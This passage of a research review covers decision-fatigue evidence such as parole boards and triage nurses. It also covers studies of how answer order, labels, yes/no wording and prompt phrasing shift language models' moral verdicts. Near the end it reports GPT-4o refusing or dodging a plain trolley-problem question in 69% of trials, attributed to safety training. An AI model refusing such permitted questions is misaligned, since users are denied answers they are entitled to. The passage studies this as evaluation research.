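or 13% instead of 36%. The later a case comes in the session, the less time is likely to remain, so the favorable rate falls toward zero. The long cases that she postpones open the next session and raise the rate there to about 45%.

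This explanation requires the judge to know roughly how long the next case will take, and Danziger and colleagues say that judges knew nothing about upcoming cases. Glöckner replies that a rough clue would be enough, such as the amount of paperwork or the presence of a lawyer. He also simulated a judge with no foresight, who stops only after a case has run past the limit. This stopping rule alone produced no decline. But the original graph left out the last 5% of cases in each session to avoid relying on very small samples. Cases that run past the limit are more likely to be long, and therefore more likely to be favorable, so the cut removes a disproportionate share of favorable rulings. When the simulation included both the cut and a slight correlation between successive rulings, the favorable rate fell by about 15 percentage points.

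He estimates that time management could explain a fall of 15 to 45 points. It doesn't easily explain why the first case of the day did so well, since judges would rarely carry a case over from the day before. It also doesn't explain why the rate started at 65% rather than 45%. The simulation shows that the hungry-judge effect was probably exaggerated, but doesn't rule out a smaller one.

### New rulings from the same setting

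Levav and Avnaim-Pesso later studied the Israeli boards again with two other researchers and newly collected data. *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 804 rulings on new parole requests, this time including the end of each session. The share of successful requests fell from about 60% to around 30%, roughly half the original decline. Each additional place in the queue reduced a prisoner's chance of parole by 1.38 percentage points, with other factors held constant.

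They tested both objections. Prisoners heard later in a session did have lawyers less often, as Weinshall-Margel and Shapard had said, but the other 11 characteristics they checked showed no clear trend. The chance of parole fell as the session went on, both for prisoners who had lawyers and for those who did not. If judges were postponing long cases until after the break, cases near the start of a session should have taken longer, but they didn't. The decline also persisted when they left out the last case or the last five minutes of every session.

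This is better evidence than the original study, but one of its results raises a doubt. Each later place in the queue also raised a prisoner's likelihood of returning to prison by about one percentage point. Meier and colleagues attribute this to the extra time that later prisoners served. On that assumption, they estimate that parole lowers a borderline prisoner's chance of returning by 64 percentage points. That is a very large benefit from getting out a few months early, although the margin of error is wide. Perhaps the boards heard riskier prisoners later, and the files didn't record the difference in risk. Meier and colleagues consider this unlikely, because by their calculation unrecorded differences would have to matter more than three times as much as the recorded ones to explain away the effect of position on rulings.

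Even if judges do become less likely to grant parole as they hear more cases, the cause is uncertain. It could be mental fatigue, hunger or a worsening mood. In another study, asylum judges were less likely to grant asylum to earlier applicants, which is the opposite of the pattern in the parole data.

### Looking for fatigue directly

Danziger and his coauthors drew on the theory of ego depletion, which holds that self-control uses up a limited mental resource, so people who have just exerted it do worse at the next task. Glöckner cites a later attempt by 23 laboratories to reproduce this effect, which found *d* = 0.04 among 2,142 people. *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* combined results from 36 laboratories and 3,531 people and found *d* = 0.06, which was not statistically significant. The data were four times more likely if there was no effect than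 if there was one of about the size the researchers had specified in advance (0.3). When the researchers included participants whom their rules had excluded, they found a significant effect of 0.08. There may be a tiny effect, but it could not plausibly explain why a parole board would grant almost no applications just before lunch.

Laboratory tasks are short, however, and a full day of difficult decisions might be more tiring. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, studied nurses who answer calls to a Swedish medical advice line and rate how urgently each caller needs to be seen on a five-point scale. The study was a registered report, meaning that the journal accepted the plan before the researchers had access to the data. They obtained data on 231,076 calls to 174 nurses and identified two situations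 in which tired and rested nurses faced similar callers.

One comparison used 9,648 calls from the early afternoon, when the morning and afternoon shifts overlap. The morning nurses had been working for six and a half hours on average and had taken about 26 calls, while the afternoon nurses had been working for little more than half an hour and had taken about four. The system assigned callers to nurses in a practically random order, so neither group should have received harder cases. The other comparison used 4,940 calls that came just before or just after a break, in runs of at least five calls with no more than five minutes between them.

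Andersson and colleagues predicted that tired nurses would more often give their usual rating for a type of complaint, and that they would give higher ratings to be safe. Neither happened. In all four main tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect. They had planned the study to detect an effect of *d* = 0.2, half the size of one found in an earlier study at an orthopedic clinic, where the share of patients scheduled for surgery fell from about 40% to 20% over a half-day shift.

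In an earlier set of 203,100 calls, urgency ratings varied with the time of day. Different kinds of patients call at different hours, so a researcher could easily have mistaken this pattern for an effect of fatigue. Much of the older research on tired doctors and judges relied on similar comparisons.

Nobody asked the nurses how tired they felt, and some of the apparent breaks may have been paperwork. The main tests were also for greater caution and reliance on habit, so they could have missed nurses whose ratings simply became more erratic. Still, the study was a much fairer test of fatigue than the parole data allowed, and it found no effect.

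### Sleep, time pressure and moral dilemmas

Parole and triage decisions depend heavily on predictions about what a prisoner will do or how an illness will progress. Philosophers specify the outcomes in their hypothetical cases, so fatigue might affect judgments about those cases differently.

Most of the relevant experiments test the psychologist Joshua Greene's theory that approving of a sacrifice that saves more lives tends to require slow, effortful thought. If he is right, people who are distracted or in a hurry should approve of pushing the man off the footbridge less often. *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) combines 68 results from experiments with 14,003 participants. The experimenters gave people a second task to do at the same time, wore down their self-control, encouraged them to rely on intuition or reflection, or limited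 their time. The average effect was in the direction Greene would expect but was not statistically significant, even for the more personal dilemmas, which many researchers consider the best test of the theory. Mental strain may have had an effect in some of the experiments, but the average does not support the idea that it reliably changes moral verdicts. By contrast, Mihailov and colleagues found a clear order effect on the switch case with only 162 people.

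Research on sleep loss is thin, and its results are mixed. *Moral decision-making at night and the impact of night work* found that people scored lower on a test of moral reasoning during night work than in the daytime. The drop was considerably smaller than one other researchers had found in military cadets who slept two and a half hours a night for five days. The test's main score reflects how much weight people give to principled considerations, so it can fall without any change in their verdicts. *Battlefield ethics training* cites an experiment in which sleep-deprived people took longer to make moral decisions, but their decisions were no worse. In *Daytime REM sleep affects emotional experience but not decision choices*, 60 students judged moral dilemmas more severely when they saw the dilemmas again later the same day. Their choices about what to do stayed the same, whether or not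 they had napped. The harsher judgments may have come simply from seeing the dilemmas a second time.

Sleep loss may affect people's conduct more than their moral judgments. *Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making*, a review, describes an experiment in which people cheated more after a week of sleeping five or six hours a night. They may still have believed that cheating is wrong, so the experiment doesn't show that their moral judgments changed. According to the review, few studies have looked at ethical decisions specifically.

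No published experiment seems to have tested whether fatigue changes professional philosophers' verdicts on cases. Researchers could easily run one by giving philosophers at a conference the switch case at a randomly assigned time, either first thing in the morning or after eight hours of talks. Until somebody does, there is no basis for saying that tired philosophers are worse judges than rested ones, or that their training protects them.

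### Limits that rest doesn't remove

People's attention is also limited when they are rested. Andersson and colleagues based their predictions on an economic theory called rational inattention. In this theory, gathering and weighing information takes effort, so a person stops when further thought no longer seems worth it and relies on prior expectations for the rest. Fatigue makes the effort harder, but even a nurse who has just come on shift doesn't ask every question that might be relevant.

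Working memory is also limited to a handful of separate items, which is a serious handicap for reflective equilibrium. Suppose a philosopher wants to test the Doctrine of the Double Effect against 100 cases. There are 4,950 pairs to compare, which would take her more than 82 hours at a minute each. She can write down her verdicts, but to decide whether the doctrine recognizes the difference between case 12 and case 71, she has to bring the details of both back to mind. In practice she'll compare the few cases that occur to her, and those may depend on what she read most recently.

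This is a better reason than tiredness to want a machine's help. A language model can fit all 100 cases in its context window at once, although its performance may fall as the text gets longer.

### The hungry judge as an argument for machines

Advocates of automating legal decisions have nevertheless often cited the parole study. The economist Jennifer Doleac, for example, answered worries about biased algorithms by saying that human judges are biased too, and are much harsher just before lunch. Chatziathanasiou found the same argument in scholarly articles, policy papers and opinion pieces, and he thinks it distorts the choice between people and software.

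Software that advises judges may be biased against certain groups, its makers may keep its workings secret, and judges may trust it too much. Whether these risks are worth taking depends on how bad the existing system is. If a prisoner's freedom depended on how recently the judge had eaten, almost any software would look like an improvement. Exaggerating human failings therefore makes software seem more necessary than it is. Chatziathanasiou calls this "problem gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral districts to suit one party. He argues that if Israel had responded to the study by handing these decisions to an algorithm, it would have taken on new risks without fixing a real problem.

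He also worries about trust in the courts, which depend on public support for their independence. Germany's far-right AfD has already cited the study to call for judges to diet so that they would hand down harsher sentences.

Chatziathanasiou goes too far when he concludes that there is no hungry-judge effect. Glöckner's simulation left part of the decline unexplained, and the newly collected rulings suggest that a smaller decline is real. But his argument doesn't depend on that conclusion. If judges do become harsher as a session goes on, courts can make them take more breaks, as Meier and colleagues suggest, which doesn't require an algorithm.

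## Does a model's verdict depend on the order and labels of the answer options?

Most experiments ask the model to choose between options such as "yes" and "no", or "A" and "B". If a model tends to choose whichever option comes first, or the one labelled B, its answers depend partly on how the options are ordered or labelled, even in a fresh session.

In *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) gave GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, the questionnaires from 14 psychology studies about 1,000 times each. They left the temperature at its default of 1, so they expected the answers to vary as people's do. In six of the studies, including one about the trolley problem, the model gave the same answer to a key question every time or nearly every time. On a question about its own politics, it gave a conservative answer in 99.6% of runs, but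 a liberal one in 99.3% when the researchers reversed the order of the choices.

Testing only one order would have shown near-perfect agreement and no sign of a problem. Order doesn't explain all of this uniformity, since most of the model's uniform answers stayed the same when the order was reversed. The reversal also didn't change the political lean of its answers about which considerations matter morally. These leaned to the right whether the model had called itself conservative or liberal.

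### When "Case 1" becomes "(A)"

The same thing can happen when a model judges a case instead of describing its politics. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) reexamined an experiment by Takemoto. He had given models scenarios in the style of the Moral Machine, a large survey about whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. Each scenario describes two outcomes, "Case 1" and "Case 2", and the model picks the better one. From thousands of these choices, Takemoto inferred what each model values, such as people over pets or the young over the old.

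Oh and Demberg first repeated the experiment with LLaMa2-7B-chat, a small model from Meta, on 50,000 scenarios and got virtually the same results. Then they changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", and nothing else. The model now almost always chose (B) or gave no usable answer, and nearly all of its apparent values reversed.

A model that always picks the second option would seem to have no values if pets and people appeared there equally often, but Takemoto's program hadn't balanced them. Choosing Case 1 meant sparing the larger group in 75% of the scenarios about numbers, and sparing pets in 75% of the scenarios that set pets against people. A model that always picked Case 1 would therefore have seemed to care about saving more lives and to prefer pets to people.

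With balanced scenarios, some models had few preferences left. One version of OLMo, an open model, chose Case 2 in 99% of scenarios. GPT-4 chose Case 2 in 59% and Case 1 in 33%. Oh and Demberg then counted how often four of the models switched outcomes when only the labels or the order changed.

| Model | New labels, "(A)" and "(B)" | Labels swapped, outcomes in place | Outcomes swapped, labels in place |
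|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa2 7B | 53% | 65% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 10% | 78% |
| LLaMa3 8B | 36% | 39% | 43% |
| LLaMa3.1 70B | 20% | 37% | 19% |

A judge who considered only the outcomes would have a zero in every column. Mistral's row illustrates position bias. Swapping the labels changed only 10% of its choices, but swapping the outcomes changed 78%, so it was mostly choosing by position, regardless of the outcome or label there. LLaMa3.1, the largest of the four, was least affected, though the new labels still changed a fifth of its choices.

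Oh and Demberg conclude that the small LLaMa2 model lacks moral reasoning capabilities in this setting. That may be too strong as a general lesson about models, because they also found high accuracy on scenarios that weren't dilemmas, across rewordings of the prompt. The labels had the most influence when the choice was hard. Their experiment does show that researchers can't infer a model's values from its choices without balancing the order and labels of the options.

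If a judge's only bias is toward a position on the page, swapping the two options is enough to measure it. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) splits the log-odds (the logarithm of one option's probability divided by the other's) into a part that comes from the options themselves and a part that comes from position, which changes sign when the options are swapped. Suppose a model picks the rescue 88% of the time when it comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second. The log-odds of picking the rescue are then about 2 and 0. Half their sum is 1, which is the part due to the options themselves and corresponds to picking the rescue 73% of the time. Half their difference, also 1, is due to position. A researcher who tested only the first order could not separate the two parts.

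### "No" to both questions

Yes-or-no questions are harder to analyze because "yes" and "no" have their own meanings. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with people on dilemmas where one option has better consequences and the other follows a moral rule. Models showed a stronger omission bias, or preference for inaction, than people did.

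In a question such as "Would you throw the switch?", answering "no" means leaving things alone, so a model with a habit of saying "no" would seem to favor inaction. The researchers therefore reworded their questions to swap the meanings of "yes" and "no", as in "Would you leave the switch alone?" A judge who favors inaction would answer "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second. Most models, unlike people, leaned toward "no" on both, so their decision depended on which question they got.

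Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, later put question pairs in this style to three newer models, with extended reasoning switched off. When told to answer "yes or no", Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each gave opposite answers, as they should have, to only 6% of the pairs. When told to answer "no or yes", Haiku did so for 67% and Sonnet for 21%. Much of Haiku's apparent bias toward one word was therefore a bias toward whichever word came last. The order made little difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, which gave opposite answers to 54% of the pairs in one order and 52% in the other.

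People who answer surveys tend to agree with whatever statement the question contains, an effect that survey researchers put at around 10%. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models for this tendency with questions about legal texts. Some versions were neutral ("valid" or "void"?), some asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and some asked whether it disagreed, so that "no" would signal agreement. Braun concluded that, in English, models lean toward "no" whether it signals agreement or disagreement.

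His own counts don't support this. For the "disagree" questions, he compared the number of "no" answers with the number of times the model had chosen the negative option in the neutral version, although "no" now stood for the positive option. Combining the "agree" and "disagree" questions gives a better check, because a model with no preference for either word would answer "no" to exactly half of them. GPT-4o answered "no" 51% of the time, and the other four models between 35% and 40%, so if anything those four leaned toward "yes". The models did reject the statement more often than in the neutral version in every version that asked for a yes or a no. They may have been readier to reject it, or the neutral question may have favored the positive option by always listing it first. Braun's design can't distinguish these explanations.

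### Taking a "yes" apart

A "yes" expresses a verdict, but it is also a particular word in a particular place on the page. When a model gives inconsistent answers to two opposite questions, the verdict, the word or the position could be responsible. Huang designed an experiment to separate them and ran 1,353,104 trials. It covered ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, in 23 configurations that differ mainly in how much reasoning the model may do. Every trial was a fresh session at a temperature of 1.

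The 20 dilemmas come almost entirely from the study by Cheung and her colleagues. They involve sacrificing some people for others, taking from the rich, paying a ransom and helping someone die. Some models refused to answer two that involved a vet, so the main results use the other 18. With only 18 dilemmas, asking about each one thousands of times doesn't reduce the uncertainty in those results much.

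Huang asked "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" about the same course of action, which was always the one with the better consequences. The two questions differ in a single word. Half the time the instruction listed "yes" first, and half the time "no". Let *d* be the probability that the model endorses the action when asked whether it approves, minus the probability that it endorses the action when asked whether it opposes. A judge who treats the questions as opposites has a *d* of zero. If *d₁* is the value with "yes" listed first and *d₂* the value with "no" listed first, then

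word = (*d₁* + *d₂*) / 2

position = (*d₁* − *d₂*) / 2

The sum measures the bias toward the word "no", which is the same in both orders. The difference measures the bias toward whichever word comes last, which favors "no" in one order and "yes" in the other. The two terms add up to *d₁*, the total bias that an ordinary test with "yes" listed first would measure.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, without extended reasoning, had a total of −0.91, so it answered "no" to both questions in at least 91% of the usable pairs. Its word term was −0.70 and its position term −0.21, which imply a *d₂* of about −0.48. Putting "no" first therefore roughly halved the bias. The exact sizes are uncertain because only 42.6% of the planned sets of answers were complete enough to use.

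When a model answers "yes" or "no", a bias toward the word "yes" can't be distinguished from a bias toward the affirmative verdict. To separate the two, Huang had the models answer with letters, with "A" standing for yes and "B" for no in some trials and the reverse in others. Huang also varied the order of the options and whether the question used "approve" or "oppose", which makes eight combinations. Averaging over all eight cancels out any bias toward the letter A or the first option. If a model still endorses the action more often when doing so requires an affirmative answer, it is biased toward the affirmative verdict itself, which means it tends to approve when asked whether it approves and to oppose when asked whether it opposes.

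GPT-5.6-Luna had this tendency. Without reasoning, its total on the yes-or-no questions was −0.08, too close to zero to count as a bias. With lettered options, its bias toward the affirmative verdict was +0.42, the largest of any configuration, compared with only +0.04 for Sonnet 4.5. An ordinary test that reversed the question and swapped the options would therefore rank Sonnet 4.5 worst and Luna among the best, and would miss Luna's largest bias.

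### Is "no" to both really inconsistent?

Neutrality does not seem to explain Sonnet 4.5's bias toward answering "no". A neutral person can honestly say "no" both when asked whether she approves of something and when asked whether she opposes it, but she should still give two negative answers when "A" and "B" replace the words. Sonnet 4.5's bias toward the negative answer disappeared with those labels. Huang adds that models nearly always committed to one course when they could answer in their own words, which suggests that true neutrality was rare.

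Huang also reran the experiment on three models with the kind of reversal Cheung and her colleagues had used, which replaces the whole question instead of one word. In the table, negative numbers indicate a pull toward "no", toward the last option or away from the affirmative verdict. The final column comes from the trials with letters.

| Model, reasoning off | What Huang changed | Total | Word | Position | Affirmative verdict |
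|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | One word | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Whole question | −0.96 | −0.85 | −0.11 | −0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | One word | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Whole question | −0.94 | −0.58 | −0.36 | −0.07 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | One word | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | Whole question | −0.35 | −0.29 | −0.06 | +0.13 |

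The two Claude models look much the same either way, though their bias toward "no" is stronger when the second question is a full, clearly non-neutral alternative. Luna changes much more. Its bias toward the affirmative verdict falls to between +0.07 and +0.13, depending on the labels, and none of these values is clearly different from zero. It also develops a sizable bias toward "no".

So the +0.42 describes Luna's answers to questions that swap "approve" for "oppose", and it may not extend to other questions. Huang tested that design with five sets of labels, including numerals and symbols, at three levels of reasoning, and the attachment was clearly positive in all 15 combinations. Oddly, the attachment doesn't show in the yes-or-no totals, even though "yes" is also the affirmative verdict there. Perhaps a pull toward the word "no" cancels it, or perhaps it arises only when the model has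 to translate its verdict into an arbitrary label.

No single adjustment would remove the biases from every model. Each of the 23 configurations had at least one bias statistically distinguishable from zero, and 20 still did after correcting for the number of comparisons. In the yes-or-no questions, Google's two models leaned toward the first word, while every sizable position effect in a Claude model was toward the last. The same model could lean the opposite way with other labels. Newer models weren't consistently less biased. Claude Sonnet 5 had a bias of about +0.3 toward the affirmative verdict, and Claude Opus 5 without reasoning had word, position and letter biases. With maximum reasoning, however, every bias Huang measured in Opus 5 was small.

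### What reasoning changes

That last result gives some hope that reasoning before answering is enough to remove the effect. Reasoning moved Sonnet 4.5's total toward zero by 0.70, to about −0.21. The totals for Haiku 4.5 and Opus 5 moved toward zero by 0.31 and 0.28. By comparison, instructions to reflect did not reduce the influence of case order on people in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 experiment, although case order is a different presentation effect.

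In other models, reasoning reduced some biases but not others. Claude Sonnet 4.6's bias toward the last word nearly disappeared at maximum effort, going from −0.13 to −0.02, but its bias toward "no" showed no clear change. Luna's bias toward the affirmative verdict fell from +0.42 to +0.32 at low effort and +0.22 at high effort. Its yes-or-no total stayed at about −0.08 throughout, so the total alone would have suggested that reasoning made no difference. A little reasoning seems to have given GPT-5.4-mini a bias it didn't have before, as its total was +0.01 without reasoning, +0.19 with a little and +0.11 with a lot.

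The name of a setting is also a poor guide to how much reasoning a model does. On low effort, Sonnet 5 did no reasoning in 99% of trials, and Luna did none in about 60%. In one configuration, Sonnet 4.6 could use up to 8,000 tokens but typically used seven. Unless researchers count the tokens, they may be comparing two nearly identical conditions when they compare "reasoning" with "no reasoning".

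Reasoning can also change what a model favors. Huang measured each model's stance with ratings instead of a forced choice. The model separately rated how acceptable the action and the alternative were, in 24 versions with different scales and wordings. The stance, θ, is the average difference between the two ratings and runs from −1 (firmly for the moral rule) to +1 (firmly for the better consequences). With high reasoning effort, the three GPT models moved between 0.10 and 0.19 toward the better consequences. So even when reasoning reduces the presentation effect, it may also change the underlying verdict, and the ratings don't show whether the new verdict is better.

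### Close calls move most

These totals are averages over dilemmas, and the bias was far from even. When a model had a firm view, its answers to the two opposite questions usually agreed. They came apart where its stance was close to zero. Huang describes this with an equation that gives the probability of endorsing the action:

*p±* = σ((θ ± *m*) / *s*)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. The model's susceptibility, *m*, is how far the form of the question shifts its effective stance. One form adds *m* and the opposite form subtracts it. The value *s* is how gradually the answers change as the stance changes. When *s* is small, the model switches abruptly from almost never endorsing the action to almost always endorsing it as its stance crosses zero.

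Suppose *m* and *s* are both 0.3. On a close call, with a stance of 0.1, the probabilities are

σ((0.1 + 0.3)/0.3) = σ(1.33) ≈ 0.79

σ((0.1 − 0.3)/0.3) = σ(−0.67) ≈ 0.34

The model probably endorses the action under one form of the question and probably rejects it under the other. With a firm stance of 0.9, the same calculation gives σ(4) ≈ 0.98 and σ(2) ≈ 0.88. The model is as susceptible as before, but the gap has shrunk from 45 percentage points to 10, and the likelier answer is the same under both forms.

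This is a problem for anyone using a model's verdicts to test moral principles, because the cases where moral theories disagree tend to be close calls.

The equation also explains why a low average bias can be misleading. If *m* stays at 0.3 but *s* falls to 0.05, both probabilities are practically 1 on a firm case, and the model looks perfectly steady. On the close call, they are nearly 1 and 0.02, so the verdict depends almost entirely on the form of the question. A test that contains only firm cases won't reveal this.

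Huang found three models whose low averages seem to have different causes. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas and still showed hardly any effect. This is good evidence that its susceptibility is low, though the margin of error leaves room for a moderate one. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three, so most dilemmas gave a bias little chance to appear. Its stances were also unusual. In a dilemma set in Rwanda, its stance was +0.99 in favor of a sacrifice that most other models rejected. The fitted equation suggests a pull toward "no" and an opposing pull toward the first option. Opus 5 at maximum reasoning had an *s* of about 0.03, so its answers switched too abruptly to show much about its susceptibility.

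This abruptness is separate from the sampling temperature. Huang ran every model at a temperature of 1, yet *s* ranged from 0.03 to 0.95.

If the equation were accurate enough, a researcher could perhaps calculate the bias for each case and subtract it. Huang tried predicting it for Haiku 4.5 on ten new dilemmas, five from history and five about AI, and fixed the predictions before decoding any of the yes-or-no answers. The predicted averages were close to the observed ones, at −0.44 against −0.49 for the word term and −0.37 against −0.32 for the position term. But for individual dilemmas, the correlation between prediction and result was only 0.20 for the word term and 0.39 for position. Reusing the old average for position would also have predicted the new average better than the equation did. The equation can therefore roughly estimate a model's average bias over a batch of dilemmas, but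 it can't yet be used to correct the verdict on a particular one.

### The same answer every time

The largest comparison of position bias across models tested judgments of response quality, not morality. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) had 21 models from nine companies judge which of two texts was the better response to a request, and collected about 541,000 judgments. Many companies use models this way to grade other models' work. For one set of 2,391 pairs, the researchers presented the texts in both orders and measured how far each model's rate of choosing the first text was from 50%.

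The bias varied widely between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro departed from an even split by only 0.002. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, departed by 0.192, so it chose one of the two positions about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same company as Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a bias of 0.125. Norman and his coauthors had predicted that three models built to reason before answering would all stay below 0.05. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at 0.038, while GPT-5.4 reached 0.083 and DeepSeek V3.2 reached 0.094.

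An average near zero doesn't rule out order effects, because a model could favor the first text in some pairs and the second in others, which would cancel out.

Two of the most biased judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were also among the most repeatable. Both had a test-retest reliability of at least 0.95, meaning that they almost always gave the same verdict when asked the same question again. Norman and colleagues call this combination the consistency-bias paradox.

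A low position bias on this task doesn't guarantee a low one on moral questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a position bias of 0.041 when it compared texts. Its position term of −0.33 in Huang's yes-or-no questions is equivalent to 0.17 on the same scale, about four times as much. The tasks differ in format as well as subject, since one involves the order of two long texts and the other the order of two short words. Still, anyone using a model as a moral judge needs to measure its position bias on moral cases, in the answer format they plan to use.

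They also have to measure it again for each new model. The newest models in the 21-judge comparison date from March 2026, and Huang's trials ended in August 2026. Even an unchanged model can be less stable than it looks. Huang sent three models identical prompts days or weeks apart, and Luna gave the same answer only 86% of the time. Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer 99% of the time, yet with reasoning off it said "no" both when asked whether it approved of an action and when asked whether it opposed it.

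## Does a model's verdict depend on how the case is worded and the question asked?

The wording of a case and the question asked about it can both change a model's answer, even when researchers balance the order and labels of the options. The largest experiment on this used everyday quarrels instead of trolley problems. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe personal conflicts and ask strangers who was at fault.

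Four models from 2024 and early 2025 (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B) judged each post. The possible verdicts were that the narrator, the other person, both or nobody was to blame, or that more information was needed. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rewrote every post in 11 ways meant to leave the conflict unchanged, and the four models judged the new versions.

Three of the eleven rewrites were trivial edits in which Gemini removed a background sentence, changed a detail such as the weather, or added an irrelevant remark. These changed 7.5% of the verdicts. Two others retold the whole story in a different voice and changed 24.3%. The remaining six added a comment that made the narrator look better or worse and changed 10.8%.

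### How much of this is chance?

A model can give different verdicts on the same text, so a different verdict after an edit doesn't prove that the edit caused the change. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured this variation by asking about each original post three times. The three verdicts differed on 3.9% of posts for GPT-4.1 and 13.4% for DeepSeek, with an average of 8.3% across the four models. They conclude that the effect of the trivial edits was largely within this run-to-run variation.

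That is a little generous to the models. They compared one verdict on each rewrite with the majority of three verdicts on the original, and a single verdict has fewer chances to stray than three do. Suppose a model gives one verdict with probability *p* and another with probability 1 − *p*. Then

chance that three runs disagree = 3*p*(1 − *p*)

chance that one new run differs from the majority = *p*(1 − *p*)[1 + 4*p*(1 − *p*)]

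The second number is always between a third and two-thirds of the first. Run-to-run variation of 8.3% would therefore change only about 3% to 5.5% of verdicts, so the trivial edits probably had a small effect of their own. After the edits, 7.3% of GPT-4.1's verdicts changed, and chance alone would change at most 2.6%. For DeepSeek, 8.2% changed, and chance could explain all of those changes. GPT-4.1's verdicts varied much less than DeepSeek's when the text stayed the same, but only slightly less after the edits.

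Not every edit was as trivial as intended. In one published example, Gemini removed the narrator's height and weight from a post about body image.

### A new narrator, or a new question?

The 24.3% figure is the average for two rewrites. One retold the post in the third person and called the narrator "the main person", which changed 27.3% of verdicts. The other stayed in the first person and only removed the forum's slang, so that "AITA" became "Am I at fault", and it changed 21.3%. Most of the apparent effect of changing the narrator therefore also appeared when the narrator stayed the same.

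Both rewrites also changed the question and the answer labels. Instead of judging whether the writer was "the asshole", the models judged whether the person was at fault or in the wrong. A considerate person can be in the wrong, so perhaps some verdicts should have changed. The experiment can't separate the effects of the voice, the slang, the question and the labels.

Gemini may also have altered some facts. In the published example of a third-person retelling, "my ex" became "their partner". Two reviewers who checked 100 rewrites of all kinds agreed that all of them kept the central conflict, but one reviewer found unintended changes in 19 and the other in 8.

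Having five possible verdicts also makes the effect look bigger, because moving from "the narrator is at fault" to "both are at fault" counts as a change. Only 55% of the changes after a retelling altered whether the narrator was to blame at all. Those changes affected about 13% of all verdicts, so about one in eight people asking whether to apologize could still get different advice after a retelling.

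### The same story with different instructions

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva then varied the request. Normally they asked for a verdict followed by an explanation. They also tried asking for the explanation first, moving the instructions into the system prompt (a separate field that developers use for standing instructions), and pasting in the post with no instructions.

On 100 unaltered posts, asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions changed 22.5%. All three structured requests produced the same verdict only 64.8% of the time. Moving the instructions changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts but only 11% of Claude's, even though GPT-4.1 gave more consistent verdicts than Claude when the prompt stayed the same.

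With no instructions, the models often offered sympathy and practical advice instead of a judgment, and the share of answers that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Over a larger sample of 1,200 original and rewritten posts, the three alternative requests produced matching verdicts only 35.7% of the time. But that figure apparently includes these free-form answers, which another model sorted into the five categories. The sorting model agreed with one human rater on 47.5% of a test set and with another on 55.9%, so some of the disagreement may come from the sorting. The 64.8% agreement among the structured requests is more reliable.

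Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's samples don't support their conclusion that the form of the request matters more than how the story is told. To test the form of the request, they chose equal numbers of posts from four verdict categories, based on GPT-4.1's answers. Among ordinary posts, more than half of the verdicts blame the other person, and those verdicts rarely change. This smaller sample therefore contained an unusually large share of unstable cases.

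In four models that reason before answering, between 17% and 23% of verdicts changed. When these models rechecked their conclusions under all three requests, their verdicts agreed across the requests 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when they never rechecked. Models, like people, may recheck more when a case is hard, so rechecking probably doesn't cause the instability.

### "Should I?" and "Is it permissible?"

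The wording of a question can also determine whether a model answers it. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in 2025 that o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, was much more willing than GPT-4o to sacrifice one person to save several. They took this as evidence that reasoning makes models more utilitarian. In their prompt, they named the trolley problem without describing it and asked, "Should I pull the lever?"

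In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated the experiment with the same version of GPT-4o and three other OpenAI models, then tried new wordings 100 times each. One prompt described the case in full instead of naming it, and another kept the name but asked whether the act was morally permissible. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers.

| Model | Lever: original | Lever: described | Lever: "permissible" | Push: original | Push: described | Push: "permissible" |
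|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 100 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 7 | 0 | 92 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 86 | 94 | 97 | 5 | 43 | 9 |

GPT-4o said "yes" to pulling the lever in 14% of trials and "no" in 17%. In the other 69%, it refused or gave no clear answer, so the low "yes" rate mostly reflects non-answers rather than opposition. When asked whether pulling the lever was permissible, it approved almost every time.

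Himmelreich attributes the refusals to safety training, which a request for personal advice can trigger. This can't fully explain them, because GPT-4o also reached 100% when the prompt described the case and apparently still asked "Should I pull the lever?" Naming the case and asking for advice seem to have caused the refusals only when the prompt did both.

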